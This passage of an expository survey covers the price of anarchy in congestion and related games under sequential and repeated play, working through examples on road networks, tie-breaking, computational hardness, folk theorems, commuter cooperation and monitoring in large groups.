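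Costs in that example stop falling after the second user. Ties also worsen outcomes when players split a fixed cost equally. Paes Leme and colleagues stated that their logarithmic bound holds even with ties, but *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior* (Bilò, Flammini and colleagues, 2015) gives a lower bound of (n + 1)/2 for players who each choose a single machine. If players can need several machines at once, the sequential price of anarchy lies between n + 1 − H_n and n, where H_n is the nth harmonic number. With 100 players these lower bounds are 50.5 and about 95.8, so most of the improvement over simultaneous play disappears.

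In consensus games, players gain by making the same choice as their neighbours, and simultaneous play can be arbitrarily bad. Paes Leme and colleagues found that sequential play always reaches the optimum when there are no ties, but Bilò and colleagues found that with ties the ratio is exactly 3. In cut games, where players gain by differing from their neighbours, the ratio is also exactly 3, worse than the 2 for simultaneous play. Bilò and colleagues concluded that in almost all the games they considered, farsighted players did no better in the worst case than players who each made one shortsighted move from an empty start.

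Job scheduling is a partial exception. Here each job may take a different time on each machine, and the outcome is measured by when the busiest machine finishes. Under simultaneous play, the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum even with two jobs and two machines, because each job can be stuck on its slow machine while the other job occupies its fast one. Sequential play gives a finite bound for any given number of jobs n, but the bound is weak. Bilò and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio to the optimum lies between 2 to a power of order √n and 2ⁿ.

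Sequential play can also waste capacity. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy and Stability in Sequential Transportation* (da Silva, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2020) studies passengers who each choose one of several buses to a common destination. Each bus collects its passengers in a fixed order, and a passenger's cost is the distance they ride. With n passengers and m buses, the simultaneous price of anarchy for the total distance ridden is between 2n/m − 1 and 2n/m + 1, while the sequential one is 2n − 1 regardless of the number of buses. For 60 passengers and 6 buses, the simultaneous price of anarchy is about 20 and the sequential one is 119.

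### Affine congestion with two, three and four players

Affine congestion games were a natural place to look for an improvement on the 5/2 bound. The smallest example in de Jong and Uetz (2019), *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players*, has two drivers and three roads. Roads 1 and 2 each cost x, where x is the number of drivers on that road, and road 3 costs 2x. The first driver can use road 1 or 2, and the second can use road 2 or 3.

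If the first driver takes road 1, the second takes road 2, and the total cost is 2, the optimum. If the first takes road 2, the second pays 2 whether they share that road or take road 3. Suppose the second takes road 3. The first driver still pays 1, so has no reason to avoid road 2, but the total is now 3. The example does not depend on ties, because lowering the cost of road 2 to (1 − ε)x and that of road 3 to (2 − 3ε)x makes this the only subgame perfect outcome. The ratio is therefore at least 3/2.

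The matching upper bound has a short proof, which has to replace the smoothness argument because the second driver reacts. Let w(S) be the cost of a set of roads S to a driver who has it alone, and let v(S, T) be the extra cost to each driver when one uses S and the other uses T. With nonnegative constants, v(S, T) is at most w(S) and at most w(T). Let (O_1, O_2) be the optimum, (E_1, E_2) the equilibrium outcome, and R the second driver's reply if the first driver had played O_1. Three facts follow from the equilibrium condition:

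C_1(E) ≤ w(O_1) + v(O_1, R), since the first driver could have played O_1.

w(R) + v(O_1, R) ≤ w(O_2) + v(O_1, O_2), since R is a best reply to O_1.

C_2(E) ≤ w(R) + v(E_1, R), since the second driver could have played R anyway.

In the last line, v(E_1, R) is at most w(R) and also at most w(E_1), hence at most C_1(E). Adding the two resulting bounds on C_2(E), and then 2C_1(E), gives

2C(E) ≤ 3 · [C_1(E) + w(R)] ≤ 3 · [w(O_1) + w(O_2) + v(O_1, O_2)] ≤ 3 · C(O).

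The term v(O_1, R), which measures how much the second driver's reply could hurt the first, cancels. A reply that would add a lot to the first driver's cost on O_1 must have a low cost for a driver who uses it alone, so the second driver has a low-cost fallback at equilibrium.

The proof breaks down if constant terms can be negative, because sharing a road can then raise its cost by more than the cost of using it alone. Let road 1 cost 0.01, road 2 cost 0.99x − 0.98, which is 0.01 for one driver and 1 for two, and road 3 cost 1. The same moves now give a total of 1.01 against an optimum of 0.02, a ratio of about 50. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves the corresponding failure for simultaneous play and adds that polynomial costs need every coefficient to be nonnegative. A higher-degree polynomial fitted to data therefore has more coefficients that could be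 negative and put it outside the bounds.

For three players, de Jong and Uetz turned the same idea into a linear program. The only actions that matter are those in the optimum and those that the equilibrium strategies prescribe after a history made of such actions. That leaves two for the first player, three for the second and seven for the third. Resources that belong to exactly the same actions can be merged, so at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 remain. The program sets the optimal cost to 1 and chooses the cost function of each resource to maximize the equilibrium cost. The maximum is 1039/488, or about 2.13.

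| Players | Simultaneous play | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 5/2 | 1039/488 ≈ 2.13 |
| 4 | 5/2 | ≈ 2.65 |

Based on the first two rows, de Jong and Uetz conjectured that the sequential value stays below 5/2 for any number of players. The same program was too large to solve for four players, because the fourth player would have 43 relevant actions and there would be 2⁵⁵ − 1 kinds of resource. But one bad game is enough to prove a lower bound, and in a 2016 master's thesis Kolev searched a restricted version and found a four-player game with a ratio above 2.55, which refuted the conjecture. Joran van den Bosse later computed the exact value for four players, 28679925/10823887.

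### Two players of different sizes

Van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, solved the two-player case when one player adds more load than the other. In the three-road example, suppose the first driver has a lorry that counts as 10 cars, and road 3 has cost 11x. In the optimum, the lorry takes road 1 at a cost of 10 and the car takes road 2 at a cost of 1, for a total of 11. If the lorry takes road 2 instead, its cost is still 10, but the car's cost rises to 11 whether it takes road 2 or road 3. The total is then 21, and the ratio to the optimum is 21/11, about 1.91. In general the ratio is 1 + w_1/(w_1 + w_2) when the first mover's weight w_1 is at least the second mover's weight w_2, and it approaches 2 as the lorry gets heavier.

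When the players move simultaneously, the price of anarchy is highest, at 1 + 2/√3 (about 2.155), when one player is about 2.73 times as heavy as the other. Moving in turn lowers the ratio for every pair of weights, but by less as the weights become more unequal. For the lorry and the car, the simultaneous value is about 2.08.

The result also depends on how players' delays are weighted. If each player's cost is delay multiplied by weight, as when a lorry carries ten passengers, the sequential ratio is 1 + w_1w_2/(w_1² + w_2²). This ratio is highest, at 3/2, when the weights are equal, and is only 111/101 in the lorry example, where the weights are 1 and 10. With this cost, the worst ratio for simultaneous play is about 2.04.

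### Taking extra roads to keep others away

Correa and colleagues studied symmetric routing, where all drivers have the same start and destination. For two players they found a ratio of 7/5, compared with 8/5 for simultaneous play. The example that reaches 7/5 shows behaviour that cannot occur in a simultaneous equilibrium.

Two drivers travel from s to t in a network with towns a, b and c, where x is the number of drivers on a road. Two parallel roads lead from s to a, with costs x and 2x. The roads from a to b and from c to t each cost x. The roads from a to c, from b to c and from b to t cost 0, and a direct road from s to t costs 4x. In the optimum, one driver takes the first road to a and follows the route s, a, b, t, for a total cost of 2. The other takes the second road to a and follows the route s, a, c, t, for a total cost of 3.

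If the first driver chooses s, a, b, t, the second driver can take the same road to a, since sharing it costs 2 and the other road also costs 2. The second driver then continues through c, and the first driver's cost is 2 + 1 = 3. The first driver can instead take the roundabout route s, a, b, c, t, which also costs 3 when nobody shares it. This route uses both of the roads beyond a that cost x, so the second driver cannot do better than the direct road, which costs 4. The total cost is then 7, while the optimum is 5.

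The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the second driver stayed on the direct road, the first could save 1 by going straight from b to t, but in the sequential game the second driver would see that choice and react to it. Adding a small ε to the coefficients of the more costly road to a and of the free roads from a to c and from b to t again removes the ties and makes the equilibrium unique.

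### How the ratio grows without limit

With many drivers, this kind of waste makes the ratio grow. The proof by Correa and colleagues relies on a master plan, in which most drivers use far more roads than they need, and a punishment for any driver who leaves the plan.

A version with 194 drivers has four segments in a row, each with 178 parallel roads. The delay on each road is a quarter of its load. Free links let drivers go back and take more roads in the same segment, so a driver must use at least one road per segment but may use any number. In the optimum, each driver takes one road per segment. Most drivers have a delay of 4 × 1/4 = 1, but a few have to share roads, so the total delay over all drivers is 226.

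Under the master plan, the first 114 drivers move in pairs. The first driver of each pair takes two empty roads in every segment, and the second copies that choice. Each of these drivers uses eight roads with two users on each, and so has a cost of 8 × 2/4 = 4. The last 80 drivers take the least used road in each segment. The total cost is 568, which is slightly more than 5/2 times the optimum and so already above the limit for simultaneous play. As the number of pairs grows, the ratio approaches 4.

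Suppose a driver leaves the plan and takes a single empty road in each segment, hoping for a cost of 1. The drivers who follow punish the deviator. Each finds a segment in which the deviator's roads all have fewer than four users, joins the deviator on the fullest of them, and takes one empty road in each of the other three segments. After at most twelve punishers, the deviator shares a road with three others in every segment and has a cost of 4 × 4/4 = 4, so leaving the plan gains nothing. Spreading over many roads to escape punishment would cost at least as much, because using sixteen roads in one segment already costs 16 × 1/4 = 4.

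The threat works only if the punishers want to carry it out, since each driver moves once and cannot be rewarded later. A punisher has a delay of 1 on the shared road and 1/4 on each of three empty ones, for a total of 7/4. Taking four empty roads instead would give a delay of 1 if no one else joined them, but a driver who refuses to punish would not keep those roads to themselves. After a refusal, all later drivers take the least used road in each segment. There are more drivers left than empty roads, so some roads must get a second user. The drivers who double up are indifferent between roads that have one user each, and they break the tie by choosing the refuser's roads first. The refuser's delay is therefore at least 4 × 2/4 = 2, more than the punisher's 7/4. If a driver does punish, the later drivers double up on one another's roads before they use the punisher's. Punishing therefore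 gives a driver the smallest delay of any available action.

In general there are x segments, and each road's cost is 1/x times its load. The drivers following the plan move in groups of √x, and each driver uses √x roads per segment, so each has a cost of x instead of 1. A punisher's cost is 2 − 1/x, and a refuser's is at least 2. With n = 6x² drivers in all, the ratio is at least x/8, or about √n/20.

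However the others react, a driver can always take the route they have in the optimal outcome. Each road on it then has at most n users, so with nonnegative affine costs the driver's cost is at most n times their cost in the optimal outcome. The sequential price of anarchy is therefore at most n, and where it lies between order √n and n remains open.

### How much depends on ties

Correa and colleagues call their own construction somewhat unrealistic. It works only if drivers break ties in exactly the right way at several points, and the same game has another subgame perfect equilibrium that reaches the optimum. Drivers who follow the plan are also indifferent to deviating, since their cost is 4 either way.

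Groenland and Schäfer use an example with two travellers to show that ties can have odd effects. The metro takes 6 minutes. The bicycle takes 3 minutes for one person and 5 for two, followed by a walk of 1 minute by the short path or 2 by the scenic one. If the first traveller takes the bicycle, the second needs 6 minutes either by metro or by sharing the bicycle and taking the short path, whichever path the first takes. Suppose the second shares the bicycle if the first takes the short path, but takes the metro if the first takes the scenic one. The first then needs 6 minutes by the short path, 5 by the scenic path and 6 by metro, and so chooses the scenic path even though the walk is longer.

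The second traveller has no reason of their own to follow this pattern, and the first traveller would have to guess it in advance. Groenland and Schäfer call this clairvoyant tie-breaking and consider it an objection to using subgame perfect equilibrium as a prediction. Ties can also reverse the advantage of moving first. When three drivers choose between two identical roads, the other two can always choose so that the first driver ends up on the crowded one.

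They prove that if all drivers share a start and a destination and no driver is ever indifferent, the subgame perfect outcomes on extension-parallel networks are exactly the Nash equilibria. Moving in turn then neither raises nor lowers the price of anarchy. Extension-parallel networks are built from single roads by placing networks side by side or adding one road in series. The metro and bicycle network is of this type, so any small change that breaks its ties also ends the scenic walk.

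The question is open for general networks, and Correa and colleagues do not know whether the sequential price of anarchy stays bounded in all symmetric congestion games without ties. The blocking behaviour in their 7/5 example persists without ties, when the equilibrium is unique, so some of the growth may persist too.

### Finding the equilibrium is hard

Backward induction is simple to describe but can take a very long time, because the number of histories multiplies with every player. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that computing a subgame perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete for general congestion games. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

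The proof starts from logical formulas of the form "there is a value of x_1 such that for every value of x_2 there is a value of x_3 …". Each variable becomes a player with two actions, true and false, and these players move in the order of the variables. Other players, whose best choices depend on the congestion they find, act as the formula's logic gates. The last gate adds a little congestion for the variable players who wanted the other result. The variable players therefore compete over whether the formula is true, and anyone who could predict the outcome of the game could decide whether the formula is true.

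Correa and colleagues prove a weaker hardness result for two players. They show that the problem is NP-hard for two drivers with the same start and destination, using a proof in which drivers occupy roads to keep each other away. In an example with three villages, a driver enters the region on a road that costs 7x. Each village has a road through it that costs 2x, and links with tiny costs join neighbouring villages. A bypass costs 17x.

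- If the first driver passes through all three villages, they pay 7 + 6 = 13 plus the links. The second driver would pay at least 14 + 4 = 18 inside the region, and so takes the bypass at 17.
- If the first driver leaves out a village, the second can enter and use it for 14 + 2 = 16. The first driver then pays at least 16 as well.

The first driver therefore wants the lowest-cost route through every village. On larger maps, computing that route's cost is enough to determine whether some route visits every village exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard. By contrast, a computer can quickly find a pure Nash equilibrium of a symmetric routing game.

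If no computer can find an outcome in a reasonable time, drivers are unlikely to reach it. Groenland and Schäfer add that players need to know who will follow them, what those players can do and what they want, but that in practice they often know this only for the next few players.

These objections are weaker in some games. Hardness results concern the worst case, and chess programs have long searched game trees too large to search completely. In cost-sharing games without ties, the greedy procedure finds the equilibrium quickly. The equilibrium is also easy to find in set packing games, where players take turns choosing bundles of items and nobody can take an item that has gone. Later players cannot affect what earlier ones have, so each takes the best bundle left. De Jong and Uetz (2017), in *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games*, found that the price of anarchy is 2 for both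 simultaneous and sequential play, but that sequential play lowers it to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, when all players can choose the same bundles.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

Groenland and Schäfer propose a model between shortsighted play and full backward induction. Each player in turn solves the game as if it ended after the next k moves, including their own, and then takes the first action of that solution. With k = 1, players react only to the choices already made, and with k = n, the number of players, they look all the way to the end. For a fixed k, the outcome can be computed quickly, and the model fits experimental evidence that people reason backward only a few steps.

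On extension-parallel networks with a common start and destination and no ties, every lookahead k leads to the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, so foresight does not change the total cost. It does affect individual costs, and looking further ahead can make a player worse off. Suppose four drivers choose between road r, which costs x when x drivers use it, and road s, which costs x + 0.5. Two always end up on each road, at a cost of 2 on r and 2.5 on s. If the first driver considers only herself, or herself and the next driver, she chooses r and has a cost of 2. If she considers three drivers, she expects two on r and one on s, so she chooses s expecting a cost of 1.5 and ends up with 2.5. If she considers all four, she chooses r again. Only full foresight guarantees the first driver the lowest cost.

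Shortsighted play also has a good guarantee on a wider class of networks, the series-parallel ones, which combine smaller networks side by side or end to end. If drivers with a common start and destination enter one at a time and each takes the route with the lowest current cost, the result minimises Rosenthal's potential, and with affine costs the total is at most 4/3 of the optimum. The two networks of Correa and colleagues are not series-parallel, because their free links let a driver use roads that would otherwise be alternatives to each other. Drivers in these networks occupy several such roads to keep others away or to carry out the wasteful plan.

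## Patient players who repeat the same game

Drivers who each move once can punish a driver who deviates only if punishing is also their own best choice. If the same drivers meet every day, they can reward or punish one another tomorrow for what they do today. This makes many more outcomes equilibria, some better than any single-day equilibrium and some much worse.

### Discounting and the folk theorem

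In a discounted repeated game, the players play a stage game in rounds 0, 1, 2, … with no fixed end, and each can base their next action on everything they have observed. A discount factor δ, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight of the future. Player i's discounted average cost is

(1 − δ) · [C_i(s⁰) + δ · C_i(s¹) + δ² · C_i(s²) + …],

where the factor 1 − δ puts the result on the same scale as the cost of one round. As Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, point out, δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another round. Players with δ = 0.9 then expect to play ten rounds in all.

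A player's minmax cost is the lowest cost they can secure when all the others try to raise it. The others choose their actions, possibly at random, and the player makes the best reply. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives a player a higher average cost than this, because the player could keep their average cost at or below that level by making the best reply in every round.

The folk theorem is a near converse. If some mixture of outcomes gives each player an average cost below their minmax cost, then for δ close enough to 1 the repeated game has an equilibrium with these average costs. The players follow a schedule that produces them, and if one player deviates, the others raise that player's cost for long enough to cancel the gain.

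The others must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In an example from Burkov and Chaib-draa, each of two players threatens to stop cooperating forever if the other ever stops. But the second player gets −2 per round when neither cooperates and −1 when cooperating alone, so that player would lose more by carrying out the threat than by continuing to cooperate. Bertrand, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic network congestion games*, note the same problem for drivers, who slow themselves down when they crowd a deviator's road. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats. The simplest credible threat is to return permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game, since no player gains by being the only one to deviate from it. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) reviews the version of the theorem that uses this threat, under which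 patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for everyone than some stage-game equilibrium.

### How repetition moves the best and worst equilibria

For patient players, the best equilibrium is optimal whenever they can divide the optimal total cost so that each player's cost is below their minmax cost. They can often do this by taking turns. The total cost of the worst equilibrium is at most the sum of the players' minmax costs.

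Two drivers choose between two identical roads, and the cost of using a road is the number of drivers on it. If one driver always uses the same road, the other can take the empty road at a cost of 1. A driver does the most harm by tossing a coin to choose a road, which gives the other an expected cost of 3/2 on either road. In equilibrium, each driver's average daily cost is therefore at most 3/2, against 1 at the optimum. Both drivers tossing coins every day is an equilibrium that reaches this limit, so repetition leaves the price of anarchy over mixed equilibria at 3/2.

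In other games the ceiling is far above the cost of every stage-game equilibrium. Suppose that ten drivers each have their own road, and the cost of using a road equals its load. Each driver can either use only their own road or tour all ten. Touring always has a higher cost, so in the stage game everyone stays on their own road at a cost of 1, and the price of anarchy is 1. If all ten tour, each has a cost of 10 on each of ten roads, or 100 in total. A driver who stays on their own road while the other nine tour has a cost of 10, which is the minmax cost.

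Now suppose the drivers follow a twelve-day cycle in which everyone tours on the first day and stays on their own road for the other eleven. If anyone skips the tour, the cycle restarts the next day. A driver who skips incurs a cost of 10 today and then faces the same cycle from tomorrow, so skipping is worthwhile only if the cycle's discounted average cost, counted from the day of the tour, is above 10. For δ of at least 0.985, that average is below 10, so no driver gains by skipping. The undiscounted average daily cost per driver is (100 + 11)/12 = 9.25 against an optimum of 1, which exceeds the stage-game bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games.

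Such a tour is unrealistic, but the ratio grows with the number of players. With n drivers and n roads, it gets arbitrarily close to n if the drivers are patient enough. It cannot exceed n in any affine congestion game with nonnegative coefficients, for the same reason as when drivers move in turn. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) describes the larger set of equilibria as good news for an optimist, because it includes cooperation, and bad news for a pessimist, because it raises the price of anarchy.

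### A rota for four drivers

Repetition can also lower the total cost, as with the rota for four drivers on Pigou's roads. The wide road always costs each driver 1, and the narrow road costs each driver k/4 when k drivers use it. The optimum puts two drivers on each road, for a total of 2 · 1 + 2 · 1/2 = 3. All four drivers taking the narrow road is an equilibrium with a total of 4.

On the rota, two drivers use each road and the pairs swap every day. If anyone departs from the rota, all four take the narrow road forever. A driver whose turn it is to take the wide road pays 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow, 1 the day after, and so on. The discounted average is

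(1 − δ)(1 + δ/2 + δ² + δ³/2 + …) = (1 + δ/2)/(1 + δ).

If this driver takes the narrow road instead, it has three users and costs 3/4 today. From tomorrow the driver pays 1 every day, for an average of

(1 − δ) · 3/4 + δ · 1 = 3/4 + δ/4.

The rota is at least as good for the driver when

(1 + δ/2)/(1 + δ) ≤ 3/4 + δ/4.

Multiplying both sides by 4(1 + δ) gives 4 + 2δ ≤ 3 + 4δ + δ², which simplifies to δ² + 2δ − 1 ≥ 0. This holds when δ is at least √2 − 1, about 0.41.

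No driver gains from any other deviation. A driver whose turn it is to use the narrow road would raise their cost from 1/2 to 1 by leaving it, and would also start the punishment. During the punishment, a driver's cost is 1 on either road, so nobody gains by deviating then. The rota is therefore subgame perfect. The wide road also caps every driver's cost at 1, so the worst equilibrium still has a total cost of 4, and the price of anarchy stays at 4/3 however patient the drivers are.

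With n drivers, n even, let the narrow road cost x/n when x drivers use it. A deviator now pays 1/2 + 1/n on the first day, and the same steps lead to

δ² + n/(n − 2) · δ − 1 ≥ 0.

The required δ is about 0.55 for 10 drivers and 0.61 for 100. As n grows, the condition approaches δ² + δ − 1 ≥ 0, so the required δ approaches (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62. Larger groups need slightly more patience because a deviator slows the narrow road less. But people who expect to commute for years have a daily δ far above 0.62.

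### What the drivers have to observe

So far the drivers have known at once when someone broke the rota. In *Repeated congestion games with bounded rationality*, Scarsini and Tomala (2012) studied congestion games in which players see only costs. Players observe the cost of every resource in the public version, but only the cost of the resources they use in the private version. Scarsini and Tomala proved a partial folk theorem, which shows that selfish players can sustain a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

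The rota shows how private observation can be enough to deter cheating. If one driver skips their turn on the wide road, the two drivers due on the narrow road each have a cost of 3/4 instead of 1/2, so they know that somebody cheated. The other driver on the wide road has the usual cost of 1 and notices nothing. The next day, the two who noticed stay on the narrow road with the cheat and the fourth driver. The fourth driver's cost is 1 instead of 1/2, so that driver now knows too. All four use the narrow road from the second day on, as they would if everyone had seen the deviation, so the threshold for δ does not change.

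In *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity*, Yoon separates anonymity from noisy observation and concludes that anonymity alone does not prevent cooperation. Players can punish cheating without knowing who cheated, because the punishment falls on everyone.

Scarsini and Tomala also limited how complicated the strategies could be. One measure of a strategy's complexity is the number of states a simple machine would need to play it. The rota needs three: "wide road today", "narrow road today" and "punish". They found that efficient play needs very little complexity, even with private observation, if the game has a suitable structure and number of players.

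Their equilibria are belief-free, which means that each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the others have seen. In *(Ab)using Indifference*, Barton (2026) objects to this type of equilibrium in general. Players in such equilibria are indifferent between actions and choose according to private information that does not affect their payoffs. Barton proves that useful equilibria of this kind disappear if preferences are even slightly private and players' signals are independent. They can survive if the signals are slightly correlated or bear on payoffs. Drivers who share a road observe the same delay, so the objection may apply less to traffic than to other games.

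Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network, and proves that a folk theorem holds exactly when the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the others connected. Otherwise some player is the only link between two groups and can keep news of their own deviation from passing from one group to the other.

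### Commuting as a repeated game

*Daily Commuting* (Berliant, 2023) applies the folk theorem to a continuum of commuters. In its main example, four units of traffic pass through four stages in a row. Each stage has a variable link, whose travel time equals the amount of traffic on it, and a fixed link, which takes 2. In the one-day equilibrium, every link carries two units and each trip takes 8. If each commuter instead uses the variable link at only one stage, so that each variable link carries one unit, every trip takes 1 + 3 · 2 = 7. A commuter who broke this arrangement could get to work in 4 that day. If the others then went back to the one-day equilibrium for good, each later trip would take 1 longer, so the arrangement holds for a discount factor δ of at least 3/4.

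Braess's paradox works the same way. Commuters could agree to ignore the free link that lengthens every trip from 3/2 to 2. Using it would shorten a commuter's trip by 1/2 today and lengthen it by 1/2 on every later day, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/2.

These arrangements require commuters to observe one another. Berliant draws two results from a 1982 paper by Mamoru Kaneko. If almost everyone can observe the past choices of almost any commuter, the folk theorem holds. If nobody can observe anyone, an anti-folk theorem holds, and the only equilibria are sequences of stage-game equilibria.

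Berliant looked for signs of cooperation in St. Louis, where a stretch of the I-64 highway closed completely on 2 January 2008. The authorities had announced the closure years ahead, so he treated it as the known end of a repeated game. If commuters had been playing the one-day equilibrium all along, speeds should have stayed level, then risen shortly before the closure as drivers tried other routes. If threats had been keeping some drivers off the highway at rush hour, the threats would have weakened as the end approached, and speeds should have fallen before rising.

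At a sensor near the city centre, evening rush-hour speeds did fall in early October 2007, while the number of cars rose. The morning data showed a smaller effect. Berliant concludes that commuters returned to the one-day equilibrium two and a half to three months before the end. He argues against weather, accidents and shopping as explanations, because the worst weather comes later in the year, accidents would have reduced the number of cars, and most shopping malls lie well outside the city.

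The evidence is thin, covering two sensors for one year, and Berliant calls it preliminary. He could not use the autumn of 2006 as a comparison, because the city's baseball team won the World Series and disrupted traffic. To check for weather, he used a second sensor further out, where speeds did not fall, but traffic there already moved at the speed limit. An ordinary autumn rise in traffic could have slowed the busy stretch and left the quiet one unaffected.

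He also concludes that if commuters already keep to an efficient arrangement, a congestion toll could move them to a worse equilibrium. In his example, the government charges a toll of 1 on each variable link, equal to the delay that an extra commuter imposes on others at the optimum, and returns the revenue equally to everyone. He describes an outcome in which half the commuters take the variable links at the first two stages and the other half take them at the last two. Each commuter then has a travel cost of 8, pays 2 in tolls and gets 2 back, for a net cost of 8 instead of 7.

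But this outcome is not an equilibrium, even with threats of retaliation. A commuter who took the fixed link at every stage would have a travel cost of 8, pay no toll and still get 2 back, for a net cost of 6. However the others retaliated, that commuter could keep taking the fixed links and have a cost of at most 8 on every later day.

This toll removes every inefficient equilibrium from the example. When a variable link carries x units, a commuter who picks the cheaper link at that stage pays the smaller of x + 1 and 2, less a rebate of x/4. That is at most 7/4, so a trip never costs more than 7, the optimal average. Without the toll, the maximum is 8. Berliant is right that a toll gains nothing where commuters already cooperate, but this toll works without commuters having to watch or punish each other.

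### Why the threat fades in a crowd

With 100,000 drivers on the rota, one deviator changes the cost of the narrow road by 1/100,000, which is enough to trigger the punishment if everyone measures costs exactly. In a continuum of drivers, one deviator changes nothing that anyone can see. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, found that this gap between large finite games and continuum games disappears when players observe one another's actions with noise, provided that the total noise does not shrink too fast as the number of players grows.

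Economists first worked this out for markets. Green (1980), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, showed that firms in a large market are too hard to observe to sustain collusion unless information is extraordinarily precise. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, studied the question for anonymous games, in which only the numbers choosing each action matter. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2001) showed that in any large game only a few players are pivotal enough to have a reason to look beyond the current round.

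Pai and colleagues turned these limit results into a bound for any number of players. Suppose that everyone sees the same noisy signal after each round, and that costs lie between 0 and 1. Let γ be the most by which one player's switch can change the probability of any set of signals. A player who switches can be punished only through the signal, so the switch raises their expected future average cost by at most γ. Today's saving has weight 1 − δ and the future has weight δ, so in equilibrium

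saving from switching ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · γ.

This must hold after every history, so if γ is small, the players are close to an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Pai and colleagues measure the signal's sensitivity to a switch more generally, with a definition from data privacy research: a switch multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε and adds at most γ. The bound then becomes δ/(1 − δ) · (ε + γ). If the players see separate private signals, play is close to a correlated equilibrium instead.

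A driver whom the rota puts on the wide road would save 1/2 − 1/n by switching to the narrow one. Suppose that an app reports the share of drivers on the narrow road each evening, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 drivers, γ is about 0.008, so δ must be at least 0.984, which means that drivers must expect at least 63 more commutes. With 100,000 drivers, γ is about 0.00008, and they must expect at least about 6,300 more, or 25 years of working days. Even these minimums may not be enough to sustain the rota.

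If the noise came only from drivers' independent mistakes, the error in the share would shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of staying at 5 points. One driver's effect shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so γ would still tend to zero.

Noise in large games weakens harmful threats as well as helpful ones. Pai and colleagues point out that this removes the bad equilibria that only threats support, and so brings the price of anarchy of the repeated game back towards that of the stage game.

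Berliant argues that large commuting games escape this problem because of a snowball effect. If one car leaves slightly early, it slows the cars around it, the next group catches up and slows too, and soon everyone notices. This is a reasonable description of dense traffic, but a stalled lorry or a shower of rain would have the same effect, so drivers would still have to tell a deviation from a chance delay. Berliant suggests that they could wait for several bad days before punishing, but this would let a deviator benefit for several days first.

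### What observing individuals restores

The standard folk theorem holds the group and its information fixed as δ approaches 1, so it does not show how much patience a larger group needs, as Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Topics in Repeated Games*. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) let group size, information and δ vary together in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. In their opening example, N players get one public signal per round showing only whether everybody cooperated. Without noise, this signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection changes it. If each player makes independent mistakes, however rarely, the signal cannot sustain cooperation in large groups, because somebody almost always defects by accident.

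The channel capacity C is the most that one round's signal can reveal, on average, about the players' individual actions. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. If the app reports the share of drivers on the narrow road as a whole percentage, C is at most ln 101, about 4.6, however many drivers there are. For cooperation to remain possible, the expected number of rounds must then grow at least in proportion to N.

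Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the expected number of rounds must be exponentially large in N if punishment is collective, with all players gaining and losing together, as they do when everyone abandons the rota. A group punishment needs a threshold, such as a maximum number of drivers on the narrow road, and a single driver almost never determines whether the group crosses it.

Separate information about each player largely removes the problem, since C then grows with N. Random checks are nearly as good as any other method. If each player is checked with probability C/N in each round, a folk theorem holds once (1 − δ)N · log(N)/C is small. This condition matches the impossibility result except for the factor log N.

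For the rota, suppose that cameras identify each driver on a random one day in twenty. The group could make any driver caught cheating give up their next twenty turns on the narrow road. A driver saves just under 1/2 by cheating and loses 1/2 with each missed turn, so the expected loss of 1/20 · 20 · 1/2 = 1/2 slightly exceeds the saving, before discounting. The calculation is almost the same for 100 drivers as for 100,000, and nobody else's rota changes.

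Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a real cartel of this type, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers who account for over 90% of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales and can impound a violator's syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize the farm. Members do not appear to fear that one member's cheating will set off a price war.

Observing individuals does not help if the response cannot distinguish between them. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a large player who faces many small players and observes each one's actions with noise. If the large player has only a limited number of actions, the small players still become negligible as their number grows. A traffic authority that can only open or close a lane is an example of such a large player.

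Stubborn players, who always take the same action whatever happens, are another obstacle to cooperation. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study groups that can include such players. If the stubborn action always gives a better result than the population average, cooperation fails in large groups even when rewards and punishments can target individuals. Taking the narrow road every day comes very close to meeting this condition, since it never takes longer than the average trip and is faster whenever anyone uses the wide road.

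### Threats and regret

Regret is calculated with the other players' recorded moves held fixed, so it leaves out the reactions that keep players on a schedule. Each of the four drivers on the rota therefore has a regret of 1/8 per day, and with n drivers the figure is 1/4 − 1/(2n). A no-regret learner would leave the rota. No-regret play on these roads leaves at most one driver on the wide road in the long run, because with two or more there, each of them would save by moving. For four drivers the average total is then at least 3.25, compared with 3 on the rota.

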